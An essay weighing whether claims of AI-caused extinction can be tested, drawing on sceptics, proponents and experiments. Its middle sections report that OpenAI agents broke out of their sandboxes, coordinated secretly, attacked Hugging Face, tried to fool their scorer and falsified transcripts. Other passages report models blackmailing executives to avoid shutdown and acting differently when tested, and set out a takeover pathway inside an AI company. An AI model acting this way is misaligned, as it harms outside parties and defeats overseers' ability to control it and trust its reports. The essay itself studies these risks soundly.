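When Elon Musk responded to the Riemann proof by declaring that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun called it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" in a post of 22 November (reproduced in NDTV, 2026). He pointed out that there was still no "level-5 autonomous driving", although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and Musk's company has billions of hours of data. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

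Level 5 is the top of a driving-automation scale from SAE International, an engineers' association. A level-5 car can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions that a human driver could manage. A level-4 car drives itself only within limits, such as one city or good weather. LeCun is right that no car has reached level 5, but the gap is smaller than he suggests. Waymo's level-4 taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. In 2025 Waymo's own researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles these cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. An independent count would be more convincing, but a fleet that did as badly as LeCun implies could hardly have produced that number.

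An anonymous user replied that the 17-year-old had also received 17 years of training. LeCun would find this hard to dispute, because his own calculation about the optic nerve depends on the same idea.

His remark about robots has held up better. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid household robot, and offered to have an employee steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. An eight-year-old, by contrast, can clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen.

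How much this matters for extinction risk depends on which abilities a catastrophe would require. If machines must be able to run mines and chip factories before they can do without people, as Richards and his co-authors argued, then the clumsiness of today's robots is reassuring. If the danger begins with hacking, or with AI systems that improve AI systems, a machine that is bad at housework could still be dangerous. Alex Turner, whose power-seeking theorem was a reply to LeCun among others, told an NDTV conference in October that models were already superhuman in some fields but struggled with things people find easy. He thought superintelligence might be a year to 18 months away.

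Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", according to Understanding AI. The hypothesis's best-known appearance in the literature on AI risk is in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where a machine asked to prove it turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Claude proved it with far less hardware. Bostrom was describing a much more powerful machine with no limits on its objective, so this doesn't refute him, but it does show that an AI can prove the theorem without behaving like the machine in his story. Understanding AI also raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for such proofs does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might still be unable to do everyday planning.

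### Ng asks GPT-4 to destroy humanity

In late 2023, just after taking part in the Senate forum on AI risk, Andrew Ng tried to persuade GPT-4 to kill everyone. Thubron's *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat* describes the attempt. Ng's prompts involved a function for triggering global thermonuclear war. He then tested Russell's climate example by asking the model to reduce carbon emissions and adding that humans were the biggest cause of them. He tried various wordings, and GPT-4 never suggested wiping anyone out. One of its proposals was a publicity campaign about climate change.

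Ng concluded that such models obey the law and avoid harming people by default, and that a misaligned AI was extremely unlikely to destroy humanity by accident because of a badly worded request. He worried more about terrorists or a hostile state using AI to make a bioweapon.

The test is fair evidence against the crudest version of the fear, because a machine that followed instructions to the letter, with no regard for what people obviously want, would have failed it. But a few clean runs reveal little about rare failures. A model that did something terrible in 5 percent of runs would still have a 36 percent chance of getting through 20 runs without a fault (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, a tester needs about 300 clean runs. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

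Ng's test was also easy for GPT-4 to pass, because he offered it an absurdly evil option in a short conversation and it had nothing to gain by taking that option. A long, frustrating job is a harder test, especially if the model can go wrong in small steps.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each exercise names a piece of software and a weakness in it. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag, which proves that it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the exercises were impossible, which the benchmark's developers had not realised.

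*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next, between 7 and 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that people cannot trust. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and obtained the message traffic and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

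The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had at first said that they were after the answers to the test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got its flag by the wrong route, so they spent the following days looking for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it.

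The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never turned on the check the agents expected, so the flags they already had would have earned full marks.

The agents' written reasoning often shows that they knew the attack had nothing to do with their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Still, one agent decided against deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", although it kept using the access it had gained. Another proposed writing to a real person but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating someone to get into a system).

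The agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. They succeeded in parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, where the agent appeared to do one thing while it did another. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, adds that all the cases the team saw were small tests and easy to notice, and that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" because they were targeting the scorer. The altered transcripts would still have misled anyone who relied on them.

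If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 percent of all the agents, and at most 6 percent used the message board. But many of the rest probably never came across the board, and more than half of the agents that used it joined the attack. The investigators studied only agents that had been on the board, so their data cannot show how the others would have behaved.

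The investigation had other limits. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms and confined it to that one week, though the episode lasted about two months. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could redact the report. Because three people could not read so much material in six days, they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that these included GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. Wijk found the AI analysts credulous, and he and his colleagues could not be sure they would have noticed if one had lied. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, but the explanation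 of why the agents acted as they did is less certain.

### Leaky sandboxes or unsanctioned goals?

In his *Fortune* interview of 1 October, LeCun blamed the sandboxes and said the agents had done what they were asked. Constantin (2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*) reports that LeCun also thinks many AI companies lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

LeCun is right about the sandboxes. If they had held, Hugging Face would have noticed nothing. A reader of Cotra's essay on the attack wondered why OpenAI had not run the tests on a machine with no internet connection. But LeCun's diagnosis fits badly with his earlier reason for confidence. Kahn reports that in 2023 he said people were "not stupid enough" to give great power to systems they had not thoroughly tested inside sandboxes. Three years later, some of the most skilled AI developers in the world built a sandbox that failed.

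LeCun's statement that the agents did as they were asked is harder to defend. OpenAI asked each agent to get into one piece of software through one weakness. Nobody asked the agents to enter another company's computers, and many of them recognised this in their reasoning. LeCun might mean more loosely that OpenAI had trained the agents to pass tests and they were trying to pass one. That is probably true, but then he agrees with the proponents about the cause, because they also think that training for results can produce a system that treats rules as obstacles.

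Ng, who sees the incident as a set of engineering problems, also warned about responsibility. According to NDTV Profit, he said that businesses have an incentive to plead "my rogue AI did it", and that people should hold the humans who run the systems responsible. This is sensible whatever happened inside the agents. But it does not show that the agents are mere tools, since owners are also responsible when their dogs bite.

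Most proponents would also call this an engineering problem, but they doubt that current engineering methods will be enough as the systems improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents.

Cotra went much further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She compared the incident with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, such as a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. In this incident, over a thousand agents cooperated for days on projects too big for any one of them. She thought this was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", meaning a takeover that begins inside an AI company. Agents could set up a hidden operation on the company's own computers, recruit newer models into it and weaken the systems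 meant to detect it, while people handed more and more of the company's work to them. She expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

She admits that the July agents "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky". Her percentage is an impression, and she gives no way to measure the remaining distance. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the report suggests that they had any aim beyond it. An agent would need a reason to keep an operation going for months, and the July incident does not show where that reason would come from.

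One commenter on Cotra's essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communication and concealment are useful for doing so. That would make them instrumental goals, like the coffee robot's goal of not being switched off. This explains most of what the agents did, but it explains less well why some risked failing their own exercise so that the others could learn something. Some of those agents believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose, and one called its own sacrifice "rational" for that reason. But Cotra reports that agents often helped the group even when it did nothing for their own task. They may have learned this from human writing, in which people often stand by their comrades.

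The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 similar cases before the July attack, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from sandboxes and some made up results. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had cheated on tests unrelated to hacking, one involving a protein database and another a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, told reporters that this suggests the problem has deeper roots, according to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*. If so, better security around hacking tests alone won't solve it.

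The claim that today's systems show no precursors of the feared behaviour is no longer true. Agents have broken into other people's systems, tampered with records and kept quiet about it, all against their developers' wishes. Nobody has yet caught one trying to gain power over people or to keep running after its task had ended, which would be much closer to what proponents of the extinction argument fear.

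### Blackmail in a laboratory

Researchers also study harmful behaviour in experiments, because accidents have no control group. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, whose co-authors include Evan Hubinger. The researchers gave 16 leading models from several companies the role of an assistant that handles email at a fictional firm. In the best-known version, the model is not told to protect itself. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon and replace it with a system that has a different goal.

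The researchers ran the scene 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models almost never made the threat.

Further variations bear on the dispute between Russell and LeCun over the off switch. In one, the replacement would pursue the same goal as the original model, so the original no longer needed to survive for its task to be done. Blackmail became less common, as Russell's argument implies, but his argument cannot explain why many models still did it. The imitation of human writing that Bengio described may account for the rest. In another variation, the researchers added plain instructions, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, which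 should have worked on LeCun's view. The instructions helped a great deal, reducing the blackmail rate from 96 percent to 37 percent, but were far from sufficient.

The blackmail scenario was contrived, as its designers acknowledged. They had deliberately closed off the harmless options, and real executives seldom leave evidence of an affair in the inbox of the AI system they are about to replace. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The models may also have noticed that the scenario was artificial. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1 percent of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. A sceptic can say that a model's behaviour in a fictional scenario is evidence only about fictional scenarios, but that explanation would predict more blackmail when the model thought the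 story was made up, not less. These figures do not establish that believing the story causes the blackmail, because runs in which the model takes the story at face value may also differ in other ways.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, had general doubts about such work. Their *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) examines research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They report no experiment of their own, and compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

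Attempts to teach apes language began with impressive anecdotes. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", her trainers thought she had coined a compound word. She may simply have been naming the water and then the bird. In 1979 the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues analysed more than 19,000 combinations of signs made by another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. They saw on film that Nim's teachers had often unintentionally prompted him by making the same signs just before he did, and enthusiasm for the research collapsed.

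Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming. They think that it relies too much on striking anecdotes, that many studies lack proper control conditions or a clear hypothesis, and that researchers describe models with words such as "pretend" or "want", which take for granted what the studies are supposed to test. In 2023, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. Melanie Mitchell found that a human researcher had suggested the site and carried out the steps for the model. GPT-4 did come up with the lie, but the story that it hired a human on its own initiative was wrong.

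Some of this criticism does not apply to *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested many models, repeated each run and varied the conditions one at a time. But the rates depend on a scenario that its designers adjusted until it produced the behaviour, so they are a poor guide to how often models would do such things elsewhere. Vocabulary is also a problem in the METR report. Agents wrote of sacrifice and of obeying the collective, but a language model can produce such words as easily as Nim could copy a sign, so they are weak evidence of an inner loyalty.

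Summerfield and colleagues' analogy with ape research has a limit. The ape researchers were testing for language, which required the signs to mean something to the ape. But the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems, whether or not the words meant anything to the agents. Nobody prompted them to do it, as a teacher might prompt an ape, since OpenAI wanted them to do something else.

### What would separate the readings

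LeCun's account and the proponents' account make different predictions about how often agents will try to escape a well-built sandbox. If leaky sandboxes are the whole problem, agents in a secure one should work on their exercises and report any that are impossible. If training has taught agents to treat every obstacle as something to get around, they will keep trying to escape even when the sandbox stops them. Developers can test the two accounts by recording attempts, but not by counting successful escapes, because a secure sandbox prevents those in either case.

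OpenAI could run the July models again in a sealed environment, giving half of the agents solvable exercises and the rest impossible ones. Half of each group would also receive a plain instruction not to leave the exercise or change the scoring. If attempts to do either all but disappeared among the agents with that instruction, LeCun would have the better explanation. Ng would be right about the future if the rate also kept falling from one generation of models to the next as developers fixed faults. Attempts that continued despite the ban, or that became more common in models trained to be more persistent, would support the proponents, particularly if they also occurred in office work. METR has asked for outside researchers to be allowed to run the models involved and examine their training data. It also wants investigators to find out whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances.

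The agents would have to mistake the test for real work, because the blackmail experiment suggests that models behave better when they think they are being tested. The test would also have to be large, because even a rate of one attempt in a thousand would produce 30 attempts among 30,000 agents, and in July a single agent set up the main message board.

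## Can the extinction claim be tested?

Rerunning the July models in a sealed environment would show how those agents behave. But several sceptics doubt that any experiment could show whether AI will one day cause human extinction, because they think the claim is too vague for any result to count against it.

In June 2023, Andrew Ng promised in *Existential Risk?* to keep an open mind, talk to people who took the danger seriously and report what he learned. He reported back that Halloween in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter in his company's newsletter, The Batch. The people he had consulted worried that someone might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI system might inadvertently drive humans extinct, as humans have done to other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they came down to "it could happen". He wrote that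 showing it couldn't happen would be like proving a negative, and that he also couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, argued in 2023 that anyone who calls AI an extinction risk should explain how the extinction would happen. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, told ABC News that much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis", a remark the institute reproduced in *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). Her colleague Heidy Khlaaf went further in September 2026, saying in a CNN report republished by Scripps News that "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments."

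Cristianini and Khlaaf are asking for different things, one for a detailed scenario and the other for a testable claim. A novel can describe the end of the world hour by hour without making it testable, whereas anyone can check a prediction that a certain horse will lose this afternoon, even if it doesn't explain how.

### What a date changes

The claim "AI will some day cause human extinction" gives no date. If people are alive in 2040, a believer can still expect extinction by 2050, and in 2050 can expect it by 2100. No finite number of years without extinction can contradict the claim, so Khlaaf is right about it. Popper classed all claims that a certain thing exists somewhere or will happen at some time as unfalsifiable.

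The denial, "AI will never cause human extinction", is easier to falsify in principle, because a single event would contradict it. But nobody would be left to record that event, so anyone who checks the denial will always find that it has held so far.

The extinction claim can be falsified if it includes a date. If anyone is alive on 1 January 2036, the statement that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2035 is false. Jacob Coxon warned that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, but survival wouldn't contradict "could". Evan Hubinger gave a date and a probability. But if the risk over ten years is a little more than 10 percent, people will probably survive even if he is right, so their survival would be only slight evidence against him. These tests also give a result only after the deadline, which is not much help in avoiding the disaster.

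A claim can also specify a condition instead of a date. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If someone builds a superintelligence by present methods and people survive alongside it, the title's claim is false. The claim is therefore falsifiable, but testing it requires building a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares hope nobody does.

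### A chain of steps that people can check

The way out is to make predictions about what would happen before the disaster. Bengio tried this in June 2023, in a list of questions and answers that he wrote partly because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He suggested that experts stop trying to predict catastrophe directly and consider four better-defined statements, all on the assumption that society and its laws do not change much:

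- Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- If so, somebody will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- Or somebody will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- Even then, existing defences will protect humanity.

Bengio meant this as a poll, and only one of the four statements has a deadline. But a proponent could be more specific. For example, someone who believes the vague sentence "AI agents could get out of control and kill us all" might commit to the following chain of claims, in which the dates and numbers are only illustrations.

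| Prediction | What would contradict it | Can anyone test it now? |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, agents will still try to get round their controls in at least one long task in 1,000, despite a plain ban | Large trials in sealed environments that find fewer attempts | Yes |
| By the end of 2028, agents will be able to do most of an AI company's research without human help | Companies that still need people for most of it | Yes, with each new model |
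| By the end of 2029, agents will be able to hide forbidden work from their human monitors for a month | Staged exercises in which the monitors catch them | In part |
| By the end of 2031, an escaped system will be able to gain money, computers and helpers faster than people can take them away | Escaped systems that people shut down within days | Only in simulation |
| By the end of 2035, such a system will be able to kill everyone and keep itself running | Proof that every available method would leave survivors | Only by calculation |

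Trials of the 2027 models would seriously weaken the case of a proponent who had accepted this chain if they found almost no attempts to get round the controls, and they could be run without anyone dying. The later claims in the table are harder to test safely. The only way to check whether an escaped system can outgrow people's efforts to stop it is to let one escape, which is what they are trying to prevent.

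A failed prediction would refute only this chain. Someone could still believe that terrorists will use AI to make a plague, which does not require an agent to escape. Sceptics may see this as the slipperiness Ng complained about. They would be justified if proponents switched to a new route each time an old one failed and stayed as worried as before. Proponents who accept the test should become less worried with every important route that fails.

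### Does a warning need a pathway?

Soares thinks it doesn't matter exactly how an AI would kill people. He told CNN that he worries less about an AI that takes people's nuclear weapons than about one that begins with hardly any resources and ends up building "its own nukes" or something more advanced. He argues that once a system could improve itself, it would find methods that no human can imagine.

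Proponents often use chess to defend predicting extinction without specifying how it would happen. A beginner playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict any of its moves. This shows that a prediction can be sound without a pathway. But the beginner's confidence rests on thousands of recorded games between strong programs and weaker players, and no such record exists for superintelligences and humanity. Eric Xing calls the appeal to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving".

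Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who expects the dangers of AI to come gradually, criticized such appeals in 2017. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, published in MIT Technology Review, he imagines showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton sees it play music, do sums and light up a dark room, but he doesn't know how it works, so he can't tell what its limits are. He might think it could turn lead into gold, and he wouldn't guess that it needs recharging. Brooks thinks people are in the same position with distant technology, and that once they treat it as magic, whatever they say about it "is no longer falsifiable". When people told him that he didn't understand how powerful future AI would be, he replied that this was not an argument.

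People who do not know the limits of a future machine cannot assume that it has none, and Soares's remark to CNN comes close to doing so. But they also cannot assume that the limits will keep them safe. Newton would have been wrong to insist that a phone could not possibly carry his voice to China.

Brooks also predicted that merely annoying machines would come first, then "really grumpy" ones, then machines less intelligent and less belligerent than an evil superintelligence, which would come much later if at all. If he is right, the extinction claim is testable. Decades of increasingly capable machines with no bad-tempered ones would be strong evidence against it, and the arrival of bad-tempered ones would be some evidence for it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit his description fairly well.

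Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, tested whether a pathway to extinction by AI can be described. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the sceptical hypothesis that no scenario can be described in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". One good scenario would refute this hypothesis, so it can be tested without an extinction taking place. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Vermeer described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published by Scientific American in 2025.

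Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but something would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable land near the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would leave nowhere habitable. According to The Sociable, the RAND report calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" but says it is unclear how AI would help to bring it about.

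The sceptical hypothesis therefore came out damaged, although Vermeer still thinks extinction would be immensely hard to achieve. He lists four things that an AI system would need, and thinks that without any one of them it would fail:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that would do the killing;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
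- the ability to keep going without people.

Researchers can look for each of these in real systems, which is a good part of what Cristianini asked for. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have seen systems capable of scheming and deception.

In the comments on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to a RAND report, one participant argues that the method of killing hardly matters once people have lost control. A system that ruled humanity could order some people to kill others, as happened in past genocides, and would have "billions of years" to finish. This is plausible, but it again leaves the extinction claim without a date. For anyone who accepts the argument, the claim worth testing is that AI systems will take control.

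### Predictions made in advance

The most thorough attack on these grounds is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate human work. It responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which argues that AI trained by present methods will acquire strange preferences and, once it is stronger than people, kill them all as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and his co-founders ask what this theory predicts about earlier systems, since they say it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence first. If the theory predicts nothing about earlier systems, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". That seems a fair standard, and it is less strict than Khlaaf's.

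Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems, including the blackmail experiments, a Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his co-founders reply that none of this behaviour is alien, since people also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler. They argue that the evidence better fits a theory that AI systems pick up human drives from human writing. This is a good objection to the book's explanation, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because human drives also led Hitler to commit genocide.

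They say the theory can't be tested, but they also say that it would "most naturally predict" that people catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens among millions of daily conversations. If those conversations count against the theory, then it is testable and the evidence so far is against it. They would answer that Yudkowsky and Soares have protected the theory from this evidence by arguing that friendly talk means little from a model trained to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned. They could be, but nobody should believe it without some specific sign.

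The comparison leaves out how much people already know about colleagues, whose cookies are almost never poisoned. People have much less experience of what lies behind a chatbot's good manners, but they can investigate it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded by studying the model's internal workings, behaviour and training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. Researchers can therefore test the claim that a model is only pretending to be nice, though so far only imperfectly and on a model that was deliberately given a hidden objective.

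Barnett and colleagues also answer the book's theoretical argument, so a reader who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum repost of their essay was unfair to complain that they accept only empirical evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which produced creatures whose tastes nobody could have predicted from natural selection. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds little of what a brain learns, while training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like raising a child, and that children mostly absorb the values around them.

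### Radio waves and aliens

Ng's comparison is better than it may look. Neither the alien claim nor the extinction claim gives a date, and both involve a party more powerful than humanity whose intentions are unknown. Neither event has happened, and no argument can completely rule out either one. If those features were enough to justify alarm, people should worry about the aliens too, but hardly anyone does.

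But researchers can experiment on AI models, which they can't do with aliens. They can put a model through the same situation ten thousand times, change one condition and run it again. They can also compare each generation with the last and look for the milder misbehaviour that Brooks predicted. People also decide whether and how to build the machines, whereas they can't call back the radio signals that have been leaving Earth for about a century.

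Even the alien claim can be partly studied. Physicists can calculate how faint a broadcast is when it reaches the nearest stars, and astronomers can look for planets that might support life. Ng could reasonably say that such work should come before anyone sounds an alarm.

Ng is right that nobody can prove AI will never kill everyone, but such a proof isn't needed. People can prove a negative within limits, as when a householder shows that there is no cat in the kitchen. Researchers could usefully show that a particular model, tested in stated ways, lacks the abilities it would need to kill everyone, then repeat the work for its successor. In the June 2023 letter, Ng wrote that he did not understand how AI could lead to extinction. With these tests, he could address the narrower question of whether a given model has those abilities.

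### How scientists judge what has never happened

Nobody has fought a full-scale nuclear war, but climate scientists study whether one would cause a "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. They break the claim into separate questions about how much of a city would burn, how much soot that would make, how high the soot would rise, and how long it would stay there. Studies of volcanic eruptions and large forest fires help answer some of these questions. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put a haze into the upper atmosphere that cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius.

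Such tests can count against a warning. In early 1991 Carl Sagan, one of the scientists who had proposed nuclear winter, warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests across Asia. The wells burned for months, but the smoke stayed low and the harvests did not fail. This was evidence against one part of the reasoning behind nuclear winter, though it did not refute the theory, because oil wells burn differently from cities.

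Claims about extinction by asteroid are easier to test. No one has seen an impact wipe out most species, but geologists have found the crater that one left in Mexico. Astronomers count the large asteroids and calculate their orbits, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its path.

Bengio mentions an example closer to the AI debate, though he uses it to show that people take excessive risks. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some of the physicists involved wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not find out by experiment, but Hans Bethe and others calculated that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, and the test went ahead.

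The objection that extinction has never happened, and that nobody can run the experiment, is too broad, because it would also have ruled out the physicists' question, which was a good one. But the physicists had an equation, and AI researchers have no equation for calculating from a model's design what a successor ten times more capable will do. Evidence about the parts of the AI extinction argument therefore reduces uncertainty much less than such evidence does for asteroids.

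In September 2026 several members of the International Scientific Panel on AI, an independent body that advises the United Nations, discussed how to talk about AI's risks at an event in New York. According to Gulf News' *Panel warns apocalyptic AI rhetoric obscures real but uncertain technology risks*, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, wanted people to distinguish between what scientists know about these risks and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from it. Experts still disagree about the extrapolation. Asked about Coxon, Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive and panel member, said scientists should invest in finding out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful".

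Bengio's distinction applies to much of the dispute. Scientists know that agents broke into Hugging Face's systems against their instructions. The claim that more capable agents would go on to seize power is an extrapolation, and LeCun can deny it without denying anything that happened in July. But AI companies release new models every few months, so if researchers write down beforehand what they expect of the next one, they will soon find out whether some of their extrapolations are true.

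Barral's advice suits this well, and Bengio seems to agree with it. Gulf News reports him pointing out that if one side shouts at the top of its voice, another can do the same. Her advice also assumes that scientists can study the danger, which some sceptics don't accept. Fear sometimes prompts the research, as when scientists studied nuclear winter because the possibility alarmed them.

### Who has to prove what?

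In science, whoever makes a claim has to support it. Physicists do not announce a new particle until the odds of such a signal appearing by chance are less than one in a million. Until then, their colleagues may assume that the particle does not exist, and waiting does little harm.

Public authorities often act on weaker evidence than scientific publication requires, because waiting could lead to deaths. A drug company has to show that a pill is safe before selling it, and a regulator who suspects a fault in a bridge closes the bridge before the fault is proven.

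Xing and Bengio draw opposite conclusions from the stakes. Xing thinks loose talk about superintelligence is fine in casual conversation or debate, but that laws need a "chain of physical evidence, measurable consequences and measurable evidence". Bengio thinks uncertainty about a possible extinction calls for "agnostic prudence". He asked whether people should ignore far-off scenarios that nobody can model clearly, and answered that "unlikely" and "uncertain" mean different things. When a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, he argued, people should work on the details rather than dismiss it out of hand.

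Mistaken alarm also does harm. Ng reported in his Halloween letter that high school students were wary of AI because they had heard it might lead to human extinction and did not want to be part of that. He also feared that licensing rules for large models would cripple open-source software. Vermeer found a few conceivable routes to extinction but still rejects shutting AI down as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He favours research on AI safety, which would also reduce smaller and more certain harms.

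More burdensome policies should require more evidence. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release delays a company by some weeks, and a plausible mechanism with some supporting evidence seems enough to justify it. A worldwide halt could delay new medicines for years, so it would need a much stronger case. Xing's demand is reasonable for a halt but too strict for testing. Precaution still requires some evidence, though. Ng's comparison is a fair warning that, without this requirement, precaution would also oblige people to switch off their radio transmitters for fear of aliens.

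### What would change their minds?

If proponents have to say what evidence would count against their claims, sceptics do too. In Paris, LeCun defended his answer of no by calling the idea of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines", as Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* reports. In Seoul he ruled out a sudden takeover. Ng said in New Delhi that it was ridiculous to claim AI could wipe out humanity "because technology just doesn't work that way", according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). None of these statements specifies a date or a condition. Only a catastrophe could contradict them outright, so by Khlaaf's standard they are hardly better than the warnings of extinction.

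LeCun has come nearest to naming a test. In June 2023 he pointed out that AI could pass the American bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can learn to do in ten minutes. Until machines can do this, he said, "we are not going to have human-level intelligence", or even the intelligence of a dog or a cat, Citi Newsroom reported. The test is concrete but needs tighter wording. In 2025 the robotics company Figure released its own video of its humanoid robot, trained for the job, loading a dishwasher. That is far short of a machine that learns the task in ten minutes in a stranger's kitchen, and LeCun did not say which standard he meant.

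The robot test also measures how close human-level AI is. A robot that passed would not persuade LeCun that AI was dangerous, since he already expects machines to become cleverer than people and thinks people will control them. His claim about control is harder to test. He attributes the attack on Hugging Face to human failures in design, supervision and security, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*. People build every AI system, so LeCun could describe any accident, however bad, as a human failure. To make his view testable, he would have to describe an incident that he could not explain this way.

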